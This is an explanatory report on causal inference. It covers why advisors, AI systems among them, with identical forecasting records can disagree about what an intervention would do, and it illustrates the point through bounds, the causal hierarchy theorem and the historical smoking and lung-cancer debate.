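# When AI advisors agree on observed data but disagree about interventions

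## Why a perfect forecasting record can leave the effect of an action open

Causal inference is the study of the effects of actions and of how far data can reveal them. It differs from forecasting. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Everyone knows this about barometers, but people often don't know the mechanism behind a new drug or a change in interest rates, so they rely on advisors. In this report, an advisor is any person, theory or AI system that forecasts data and also states what an action would cause.

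The obvious way to decide which advisors to trust is to check their forecasting records. Prediction-checking oversight means judging an advisor only by how well its forecasts match data that people recorded without testing its advice. It uses records that hospitals and central banks already keep, so nobody has to try an unproven treatment to produce them. It is objective in that anyone with the same records can compute the same score. It is also hard to argue with, because an overseer can count hits and misses without following the advisor's reasoning. This helps when the advisor knows more than the overseer or is better at persuasion.

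Two advisors can earn identical forecasting scores forever and still disagree about what an action would do, as a small example shows.

### Three advisors and one table

Suppose a hospital has records on a drug. Write X = 1 for a patient who took it and X = 0 for one who did not, and Y = 1 for a patient who recovered within a month. Half the patients took the drug, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of those who took it 70% recovered, and of the others 30%, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.7 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3. As shares of all patients:

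| | Recovered (Y = 1) | Did not recover (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug (X = 1) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Did not take it (X = 0) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Assume that the records are so numerous that these shares are exact, which puts sampling error out of the way.

Advisor A takes the table at face value and concludes that the drug raises the recovery rate by 40 percentage points. According to Advisor B, the drug does nothing, and the difference arises because fitter patients are more likely both to take it and to recover. Nobody recorded fitness. According to Advisor C, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 30 points. In C's account, all the fit patients take the drug and would all have recovered without it, but three in ten don't recover because of it. The unfit patients all avoid the drug, and three in ten of them recover, though none would have if they had taken it.

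C's account may look as if the table refutes it. To see that it does not, one has to write the three accounts as structural causal models. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define such a model as a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, that produce the variable's value from its causes and from outside disturbances, together with a probability distribution over the disturbances. Two disturbances are enough here. H is a fair coin flip that makes a patient fit (1) or unfit (0), and U is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, independently of H. All three advisors can use the same equation for the drug, X = H. They differ over recovery. In each model Y = 1 exactly when U falls below a threshold, and the threshold is

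- for A, 0.3 + 0.4X
- for B, 0.3 + 0.4H
- for C, 0.3 + 0.7H − 0.3X

In A's model, the coin H affects recovery only by determining who takes the drug. In B's and C's models, H is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

In the hospital's records, X equals H for every patient, so all three thresholds can be written as 0.3 + 0.4X, which is 0.7 for patients who took the drug and 0.3 for those who did not. All three models therefore agree on the probability of each cell of the table, and so on the probability of every possible set of records. Such models are called observationally equivalent.

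The three advisors' scores must therefore tie. Suppose X and Y agree in m of n records. The probability of those records is 0.35^m × 0.15^(n − m) under each of A, B and C, so the ratio of any two of these probabilities is exactly 1, however many records there are and however unusual they are. An overseer who initially gives each advisor a one-third chance of being right will still do so after seeing the records. Changing the scoring rule makes no difference, since any such rule uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, which are the same for all three.

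Prediction checks can detect inaccurate forecasts. If an advisor forecast 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected odds against it would be 20 to 1 after about 140 records. The checks fail here only because the advisors disagree about something that does not affect the records. The disagreement also need not mean that one of the three reasons badly. In *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, Takahashi (2026) argues that people who reach different conclusions from shared evidence are too quick to suspect each other of incompetence or bad faith, when the evidence may be compatible with more than one model.

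### Seeing, doing and imagining

The models' predictions differ once someone sets X from outside. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the disturbances unchanged. Giving the drug to everyone therefore removes the equation X = H, but half the patients are still fit and half unfit. A's threshold is now 0.7 for every patient. B's is 0.7 for the fit and 0.3 for the unfit, an average of 0.5. C's is 0.7 for the fit and 0 for the unfit, an average of 0.35. The calculation for withholding the drug from everyone works the same way.

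| Advisor | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The entries are interventional claims, which describe the distribution of outcomes under an intervention. P(Y=1 | X=1) is the recovery rate among patients who happened to take the drug, which all three advisors put at 0.7. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the recovery rate if everybody took it. These rates can differ, so interventional claims need their own notation. In A's model they are equal because there is no confounder.

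The hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers, popularly called seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates the first layer with shoppers. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales data are enough to show this. The second layer covers the effects of actions, such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price. Past sales alone cannot answer that, because customers may react to the new price in ways they never had reason to before. The third layer holds counterfactual questions about a case that has already happened. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a person whose headache has gone and who wonders whether the aspirin stopped it.

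Two models can agree on the second layer and still disagree on the third. Suppose A is right, and take a patient who took the drug and recovered. Under A's equations, this patient's U was below 0.7, and the patient would have recovered without the drug if U was below 0.3. So the drug made the difference in four out of seven such cases, about 57%. Now change A's model so that untreated patients recover when U is 0.7 or more, instead of when it is below 0.3. Any experiment will still find a recovery rate of 0.7 with the drug and 0.3 without it, but in the altered model the drug made the difference for every patient who took it and recovered. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) constructs another pair of models that agree on every experiment but disagree on a counterfactual probability. Someone choosing a policy for a whole population usually needs only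 the second layer, which is where A, B and C disagree.

### How much the table leaves open

A quantity is identified when the data distribution and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. With no assumptions, the effect of the drug is not identified, but the table still rules out some values. The exact range of remaining values has been known since work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) notes that their bounds hold whatever the causal structure is.

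The derivation, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out, splits patients by what they actually did. Write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with the drug and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Then

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y₁=1 | X=1) · P(X=1) + P(Y₁=1 | X=0) · P(X=0).

The records supply three of the four numbers on the right. Patients who took the drug show their Y₁ openly, so the first is 0.7, and the two shares are 0.5 each. The remaining number is the recovery rate that patients who went without the drug would have had with it. Nobody observed that. All one knows is that it is a probability, so it lies somewhere between 0 and 1. At 0 the whole expression equals 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at 1 it equals 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. So

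P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies in [0.35, 0.85].

For the other intervention the known part is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the unknown part, the fate of the drug-takers had they gone without, again adds between 0 and 0.5. So

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies in [0.15, 0.65].

The smallest possible effect is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, which is the effect C claims, and the largest is 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70.

Better analysis of the same table could not make these estimates more precise. Suppose a model has X = H and the threshold 0.3 + aH + (0.4 − a)X, where a is a constant. Because X equals H in the records, the two terms in a cancel, and the model reproduces the table whatever a is. The effect of the drug in this model is 0.4 − a. The threshold has to stay between 0 and 1 for fit and unfit patients, treated or not, so a must lie between −0.3 and 0.7. As a increases across that range, the effect takes every value from +0.70 down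 to −0.30, and the forecasting record is perfect for each one. A has a = 0, B has a = 0.4, and C has a = 0.7.

The general formula simplifies so that the lower end of the range for the effect is minus the sum of the two cells in which X and Y differ, and the upper end is the sum of the two cells in which they agree. Since all four cells add up to 1, the range always has width 1, and it always includes zero. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives this result for any outcome measured between 0 and 1. Without assumptions, records of one action and one outcome therefore never settle whether the action helps or harms, however strong the correlation. They do cut the range in half, since before seeing any data the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes this point but notes that the result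 is often of little practical interest.

Assumptions narrow the range further. If the drug harms nobody, the lower end rises to zero, which rules out C but doesn't decide between A and B.

With more variables, finding the extremes becomes a computing problem. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, writes the two-variable case as a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The program has eight unknowns, one for the share of patients with each combination of X, Y₀ and Y₁, and four equations that relate them to the four cells of the table. The paper then works out for which larger causal diagrams a single linear program still gives the exact range.

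Observed data can refute an advisor whose estimate falls outside the bounds. If an advisor put P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) at 0.9, the hospital's table alone would show that it was wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this idea. A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, would respond to actions. The paper calls a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes the real process would produce. It shows that records of past cases cannot establish this without strong assumptions, for instance that nothing unmeasured influenced both the actions and the outcomes. The records can, however, show that a twin is wrong if its outputs fall outside a version of Manski's bounds that the paper extends to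 treatment over time. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records to assess its modelling of sepsis. The test needs no assumption about confounding, but it can only show that a twin is wrong, not that it is correct, and A, B and C would all pass it.

### What an experiment adds

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, gives a short argument that neither more recorded data nor a more powerful analysis can break a tie. It compares a model in which X causes Y with one in which Y causes X, where both variables are continuous. Both models produce the same bell-shaped joint distribution, with correlation ρ. Setting X to the value x moves the average of Y to ρx in the first model but leaves it at zero in the second, because X has no effect on Y there.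 Any method that works from recorded data alone must behave identically under both models. Its worst-case error is smallest if it answers with the midpoint, ρx/2, which is wrong by half the gap in both. Its worst-case mean squared error is therefore at least (ρx)²/4, regardless of how many records it has or how long it computes. By the same reasoning, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error for A and B is +0.20, which is off by 0.20 whichever of them is right.

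Emadi notes that the floor holds for a method restricted to the recorded data. A language model may have information that the argument excludes, such as descriptions of experiments it has read or knowledge of which of two events came first.

Experiments supply the missing information directly. Let the hospital flip a coin for each new patient and give the drug on heads. The coin now takes the place of the equation X = H, and fitness has no more say in who gets the drug. A expects 70% of the heads patients to recover and 30% of the tails patients. B expects 50% of each. If A is right, the average evidence from one patient is

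0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats,

where a nat is a unit of evidence, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable one model makes the outcome than the other. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, and 3 divided by 0.082 is a little over 36. So about 36 randomised patients should be enough. The figure is an average, and luck varies: with A right, roughly one trial in ten of that size would still lean towards B.

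| True advisor and rival | Nats per recorded patient | Nats per randomised patient | Randomised patients for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 0.082 | about 36 |
| A against C | 0 | 0.253 | about 12 |
| B against C | 0 | 0.047 | about 64 |

The zeros hold for every patient, not just on average, so a million records provide less evidence for choosing between the rivals than the first patient in the trial. The trial needs an intervention for which the rivals predict different outcomes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing such interventions one after another.

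### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that the situation in the drug example, where three stories fit one table, is the normal one. Their causal hierarchy theorem uses Pearl's three layers. For a structural causal model M, L₁(M) is its distribution over recorded data, L₂(M) is the collection of its distributions under all interventions, and L₃(M) is the collection of its counterfactual distributions. For a true model M* and a layer i lower than layer j, layer j *collapses* to layer i if every model that agrees with M* on layer i also agrees with it on layer j. In that case, knowing layer i is enough to determine layer j. In the form that Xia and colleagues restate, the theorem is that the set of true models for which layer j collapses to layer i has measure zero. (The measure is Lebesgue measure over a suitable encoding of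 models, in which those with the same counterfactual distributions count as one.) Such a set can have members, but a model picked at random from any distribution that spreads its weight smoothly over the space has probability zero of being one of them.

Ibeling and Icard show that, without assumptions, no distribution of recorded data fixes all the interventional distributions. The common summary, "data almost never determine the effects of interventions", is therefore a little too weak. They also show that "almost" is needed for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. In a fully deterministic model, for example, the interventional answers do fix the counterfactual ones.

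The word "all" matters too, because observational data alone can sometimes determine a single interventional answer. If every patient in the hospital had taken the drug, the records would give P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) exactly but would not constrain P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A more powerful model does not avoid the hierarchy theorem. Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but even a large one trained on plenty of data is not guaranteed to learn the true causal structure. Xia and colleagues defined structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. They proved that every structural causal model has a neural counterpart that matches it on all three layers, and that the hierarchy theorem also holds for the neural models. Some network therefore gives the right answers about interventions, but a perfect fit to recorded data is not enough to distinguish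 it from the others that fit equally well.

Recorded data can reveal what actions do when combined with suitable assumptions; the theorem covers only data with no assumptions attached. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a drug that 34% of patients take. Two models match the records perfectly, but one gives a recovery rate of 0.95 if everyone took the drug and the other gives 0.29. These are the highest and lowest rates compatible with the records when nothing is assumed, and the true rate is 0.5. The paper then adds to the records a background variable linked to both taking the drug and recovering, and assumes a causal diagram in which the two have no other common cause. Among patients who took the drug, 10% recovered in one background group and 90% in the other. The groups are the same size, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is the average, 0.5, the only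 value compatible with the data and the diagram.

The answer there depended on the diagram, which the records could not have supplied. A's model has no hidden common cause and B's has one, yet both produce the same table. Anyone who relies on the assumption that there is no hidden common cause needs support for it from outside the records, as medical researchers did when they argued over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

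## Smoking and lung cancer: a dispute settled mainly without experiments

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the rise. Researchers mainly suspected polluted air and cigarettes of causing the rest. German researchers had linked the disease to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists took little notice of this work until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

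*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported interviews with 709 lung-cancer patients from twenty London hospitals. For each of them, the interviewers also questioned a patient of the same sex and similar age who had a disease other than cancer, usually in the same hospital. This is a case-control study, which compares what people with and without a disease did in the past. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. The ratio is very imprecise because only two of the men with cancer had never smoked regularly, but an American study by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found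 a similar one. Doll and Hill cite its figures, in which 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages.

The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they might have recorded more smoking for those patients. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. The smoking habits recorded for those 209 matched those of the patients without lung cancer.

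Other researchers asked healthy people about smoking and then recorded who died. E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) gives the relative risk of lung cancer in that study as 10.7. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts that Doll and Hill also enrolled 40,701 British doctors, whom researchers followed for fifty years. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, reported lung-cancer death rates per 100,000 of 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. By 1964 the Surgeon General's committee had 25 case-control studies and seven follow-up studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives the summary ratios as 5.43 for the case-control studies and 10.8 for the follow-up studies.

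### Fisher's objection

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made randomisation a standard part of agricultural experiments, accepted that smokers had more lung cancer but denied that anyone had shown why. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) offered two explanations other than smoking causing cancer. The early stages of the disease might lead people to smoke, or a person's genotype might incline them both to smoke and to develop cancer. He thought the second more likely. If it were the whole explanation, the risk of cancer would be the same under do(smoking) and do(not smoking), and quitting would not reduce it. Advisor B took the same position in the drug example, with fitness in place of genotype.

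In 1950, Doll and Hill considered whether lung cancer might lead people to smoke and whether a common cause might produce both. They rejected the first possibility because the patients had taken up smoking before their symptoms began. Their only argument against the second was that they could not think of a common cause that would produce the habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, the disease.

Fisher also saw that more studies of the same kind would not settle the dispute. Supporters of the smoking theory pointed out that heavy smokers had more cancer than light smokers and that people who quit had less. Fisher called these facts "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". A gene that made people crave tobacco could make some crave it more than others, and those who found it easy to stop might lack the gene. Each new survey therefore failed to distinguish the two theories,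 like another hospital record on which Advisors A and B make the same forecast.

Fisher's lecture *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) described the experiment that would settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would pick a thousand teenagers at random and forbid them ever to smoke, and compel another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Nobody could do this, so Fisher asked for two other inquiries, one into inhaling and one into whether smokers and non-smokers differed genetically.

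Fisher asked about inhaling because, in the 1950 study, 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the smokers in the comparison group. If smoke causes cancer on contact with the lungs, one would expect the opposite. Doll and Hill reported this difference themselves, and found that it became insignificant when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex. Fisher replied that heavy smokers inhale more often, so there should have been more inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling did nothing. This was a reasonable objection to the simplest form of the smoking theory, but it gave little support to the genetic theory, which could explain the result only by supposing that inhalers and non-inhalers also differ genetically.

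Fisher found data on the second question. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) compared the smoking habits of German male twins. Habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). Critics answered that identical twins may copy each other more than fraternal twins do. *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) then reported on 53 pairs of identical twins from London, mostly female. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised together, so copying was a poor explanation for the twins' similarity.

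The twin data support one half of Fisher's hypothesis, that genes influence smoking. They don't show that the same genes cause lung cancer, or that the genes' influence is strong enough to produce the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers.

### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, took up the question of strength. Call the hidden cause G, and suppose that each person either has it or doesn't. A share p₁ of smokers have it and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers. The risk of lung cancer is r₁ with G and a lower r₀ without it. If smoking has no effect and G is the only common cause, these two risks are the same whether or not a person smokes. The overall risks are then

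R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀ for smokers, and

R₀ = p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀ for non-smokers.

Multiply the first equation by p₀ and the second by p₁, and subtract. The terms in r₁ cancel, which leaves

p₀R₁ − p₁R₀ = −(p₁ − p₀)r₀.

The right-hand side cannot be positive, so

R₁/R₀ ≤ p₁/p₀.

The left side is smokers' relative risk of cancer. If smoking does not affect that risk, the hidden cause must therefore be at least that many times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least the same number, because R₁ cannot exceed r₁ and R₀ cannot be less than r₀.

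Cornfield and colleagues put smokers' relative risk of lung cancer at about nine. For Fisher's gene to explain this, at least 45% of smokers would have to carry it if 5% of non-smokers did, and at least 90% if 10% of non-smokers did. At most one non-smoker in nine could have the gene, since otherwise the share of smokers with it would have to exceed 100%. For heavy smokers the relative risk was about sixty, so at most one non-smoker in sixty could have it. Burney's death rates imply that the gene would have to be at least 6.7 times as common among light smokers as among non-smokers, 12 times among moderate smokers and 24 times among heavy smokers.

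The true requirements are higher, because a gene that only just met both minimums could not produce a ninefold difference. A gene that multiplied the risk by exactly nine could do so only if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did. If 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had it, it would have to multiply the risk by almost 19. In general, if the gene is *a* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplies the risk by *b*, the largest relative risk it can produce is *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, each must be about 17.5 to produce a relative risk of nine. This figure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017 as a measure of how strongly a hidden cause must be tied to both the action and the outcome to explain away an association.

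The original derivation did not cover genes that come in three versions rather than two. Ding and VanderWeele worked out that case for Hammond and Horn's relative risk of 10.7. They measured the gene's link with smoking by an odds ratio and its link with cancer by a risk ratio. For the gene to explain that relative risk, both ratios must be at least 10.7, and the larger must be at least 40.8.

Some suspected common causes were far too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Abraham Lilienfeld found in 1959 that bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. By the inequality, temper might explain why smokers had 1.7 times the risk of dying of coronary disease in Hammond and Horn's study, but it could not explain a tenfold risk of lung cancer.

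This method, called sensitivity analysis, measures how far the assumptions behind a causal claim would have to fail before the claim failed too. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the 1959 paper its first and arguably most successful application. The inequality did not logically refute Fisher, because it does not rule out a gene as strong as he needed. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, explains that Cornfield and colleagues had to add a judgement about plausibility. Nobody had suggested a trait that strong, and Cornfield and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one. *Causality in epidemiology* quotes a similar argument from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's co-author, that a rival cause so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect.

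Cornfield and colleagues also tested another rival explanation, the statistician Joseph Berkson's suggestion that the non-smokers who entered the follow-up studies might have been unusually healthy. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over the years as that initial advantage wore off, but it widened.

### Three sets of assumptions that identify the effect

Cornfield's inequality limits what the hidden cause could be, but it does not give the size of smoking's effect. Researchers can estimate that size in three standard ways, each of which relies on assumptions about which variables influence which others.

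The most familiar is to measure the confounders and compare like with like. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states when this works. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a back-door path between an action X and an outcome Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into X. The path from smoking back to a gene and on to cancer is an example. If a set of measured variables Z blocks every such path, and X affects none of them, then

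P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

To adjust for the confounders Z, one takes the outcome rate among people who did x in each group z and averages these rates, weighting each by the group's share of the whole population, as in the two-group example in the last section. Doll and Hill's matching by age and sex served the same purpose. The method assumes that Z includes every confounder, which one generally cannot test from the records, as the drug example showed. In the 1950s, nobody could measure the gene that Fisher had proposed as a confounder.

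Pearl's second method, the front-door criterion, can work even when the confounder stays hidden. It uses a variable that lies between the action and the outcome. Suppose that smoking affects lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that nothing hidden influences tar along with either smoking or cancer. The gene may still influence both smoking and cancer. Then, with Z standing for tar,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

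The first factor gives the effect of smoking on tar, which has no confounder under these assumptions. The inner sum gives the effect of tar on cancer. A back-door path connects tar and cancer through smoking and the gene, but grouping people by whether they smoke blocks it.

Invented numbers show how the formula works. Let half the population smoke, and let 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Their rates of lung cancer are:

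| | With tar | Without tar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% | 3% |

The recorded cancer rate is 12 percentage points higher among smokers than among non-smokers. To find the effect of tar, we average each column over smokers and non-smokers, who are equally numerous. The cancer rate would be 14% if everyone had tar and 4% if nobody did. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 4% = 13%. If nobody smoked, 10% would have tar, and the rate would be 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%. Smoking therefore adds 8 points, and the other 4 come from the hidden cause.

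These numbers come from a model in which the answer is known. In it, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene. A person's risk is 1.5%, plus 5 percentage points if they carry the gene and 10 if they have tar. If everyone smoked, half would still carry the gene and 90% would have tar, so the rate would be 1.5 + 2.5 + 9 = 13%. The formula gives the same result without any data on the gene.

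If Fisher's hypothesis had been the full explanation, the cancer rate would have been 15% for smokers and 3% for non-smokers, with or without tar, and the formula would have given 9% under both interventions. Advisors who agree on the diagram can therefore use the tar measurements to resolve a dispute that smoking and cancer records alone cannot.

But the table cannot confirm the diagram. Suppose there is no gene, and the risk is 2% plus 10 points for tar and 4 points for smoking by some other route, such as another chemical in the smoke. Every cell stays the same, but the true effect of smoking is now 12 points rather than 8. No amount of data on these three variables alone would reveal the mistake.

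Critics doubted the assumptions in the example that made the method famous. The economist Guido Imbens reviews their objections in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). The statistician David Freedman thought that the gene might also affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer by other routes, and that nobody could measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. He knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the method. Pearl says in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect (Part 3)* that the tar calculation would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides might not have accepted the diagram. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports that real applications remain few but cites some recent ones in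 epidemiology.

*On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (Bhattacharya and Nabi, 2022) shows that a fourth variable, called an anchor variable, can make the front-door assumptions partly testable. For smoking, the anchor might be the local price of cigarettes, if price influences smoking but has no link to cancer except through smoking. The estimated effect of tar on cancer, including the predicted cancer rate at each level of tar, should then be the same where cigarettes are expensive and where they are cheap. If smoking also caused cancer other than through tar, the predicted rates would differ, because more people smoke where cigarettes are cheap. The test relies on further assumptions, including that different influences don't happen to cancel exactly.

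Cigarette prices could also serve in the third method, as an instrument. An instrument is a variable that changes the action, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. A lottery is the best kind. Suppose one offers some smokers help with quitting, and 25% of those offered it quit, against 5% of the rest. If 9% of the first group and 10% of the second later develop lung cancer, the offer has cut the cancer rate by 1 percentage point by raising the quitting rate by 20 points. Dividing 1 by 20 gives 0.05, so quitting reduces the risk of lung cancer by 5 percentage points. If quitting has the same effect on everyone, this figure applies to all of them. If effects vary, it is the average for people who quit because of the offer, provided that the offer puts nobody off quitting. If neither condition holds, the data generally give only a range for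 the effect.

Whether an instrument changes the action can be checked in the records. Assigning the instrument by lottery guarantees that it shares no hidden cause with the outcome, but Imbens points out that no design can guarantee the corresponding front-door assumption about tar and cancer. The assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the action is harder to check, because data can refute it only in extreme cases. For example, if the instrument is valid, the share of the offered group who smoke and get cancer plus the share of the other group who smoke and don't get cancer cannot exceed 100%. Few real violations would be large enough to push the sum above 100%.

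### Evidence closer to an intervention

The rise in lung cancer counted heavily against Fisher's genetic hypothesis in the 1950s, because a population's genes change too slowly to explain a fifteenfold rise in 25 years. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of his hypothesis to these time trends, while Ding and VanderWeele credit Cornfield's argument about the strength of the association. Fisher had answered that the rise over time and the difference between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause. This was logically sound, but it left him needing a second cause for the rise. He also argued that lung cancer was rising faster in men, although smoking had spread faster among women. This ignored the long delay between smoking and disease. Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only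 recently begun.

Studies of identical twins tested the genetic hypothesis more directly, because genes cannot explain a difference in health between a twin who smokes and one who doesn't. In 1996, too late to influence the original argument, researchers reported more lung cancer among the smoking twins in such pairs. The comparison ruled out Fisher's preferred confounder but not others, such as differences in the twins' work. According to StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog, studies that measured people's genotypes also found genetic differences too small to explain the correlation. Fisher was partly right about the genes, however. Imbens describes variants on chromosome 15 that have a well-established association with lung cancer, part of which may arise because the variants influence smoking.

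People who quit provided evidence about whether quitting lowers a smoker's risk. Burney reported that their risk fell, most of all among those who had stopped for ten years or more. Fisher could still argue that quitters had been different from the start, since they chose to quit. But a person's genotype doesn't change after quitting, so the genetic hypothesis gives no obvious reason for the risk to depend on how long ago someone stopped. Explaining that pattern would require another assumption, for instance that some recent quitters had stopped because they were already ill.

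Randomised trials of help with quitting only partly removed the element of choice, because researchers can assign help but cannot make people quit. The Lung Health Study, a North American trial, enrolled 5,887 smokers with early lung disease. After five years, 21.7% of those assigned to a programme of help had quit and stayed off cigarettes, against 5.4% of the others. After about fourteen and a half years, fewer people in the programme group had died. The difference in deaths from lung cancer alone was too small to be conclusive, which is unsurprising because the programme changed the behaviour of only about one smoker in six. The trial gave experimental evidence that helping people quit saves lives, but it added less on lung cancer than the twin and follow-up studies had. It also shows why an instrument's last assumption needs care, because some people in the programme also received an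 inhaled drug, which might itself have affected their health.

Experimenters could assign exposure to smoke itself only in animals. StatsChat mentions the "smoking beagles" of Duke University, which developed cancer, showing that smoke can cause the disease in dogs. The experiment could not show how large the effect was in people.

### Asking each advisor for its hidden cause

Fisher's opponents made progress once they asked what his explanation required. When advisors' forecasts are equally accurate, an overseer can likewise ask each advisor to name the hidden cause it proposes, say how strong that cause must be, and suggest where to look for it.

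In the drug example, Advisor B attributes the whole 40-point difference in recovery to fitness. If fitness is a yes-or-no trait and the only common cause, the difference in recovery equals the difference in fitness between the two groups multiplied by the difference that fitness makes to recovery. Ding and VanderWeele trace this equation to the 1959 paper. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the share of fit patients must be at least 40 points higher among those who took the drug. In B's original model the gap is 100 points, with every taker fit and every non-taker unfit. The overseer can have a doctor assess a sample of patients from each group, without giving anyone the drug. A single unfit patient who took it would refute B's original equations. B could then switch to a model in which 90% of takers and 10% of non-takers are fit, with recovery rates of 75% for fit patients and 25% for unfit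 ones. If the gap were only 20 points, fitness alone could not explain the difference in recovery, and B would have to name another cause.

Advisor A, whose model has no confounder, should also be asked what else would be true if the drug works. Fisher put the same kind of question to supporters of the smoking theory when he asked them to explain the figures on inhaling. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes how language models can automate part of this work by calculating E-values and proposing plausible hidden causes, which remain only candidates until someone measures them.

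This questioning achieves more when the association is strong. Few genes could have explained a ninefold risk in the way Fisher suggested. To explain a relative risk of 1.5, a hidden cause need be only 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, and ordinary differences in wealth or health habits can be that large. Associations of about that size misled doctors about hormone therapy until a randomised trial contradicted the observational studies.

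## Hormone therapy and job training: observational advice checked against randomised trials

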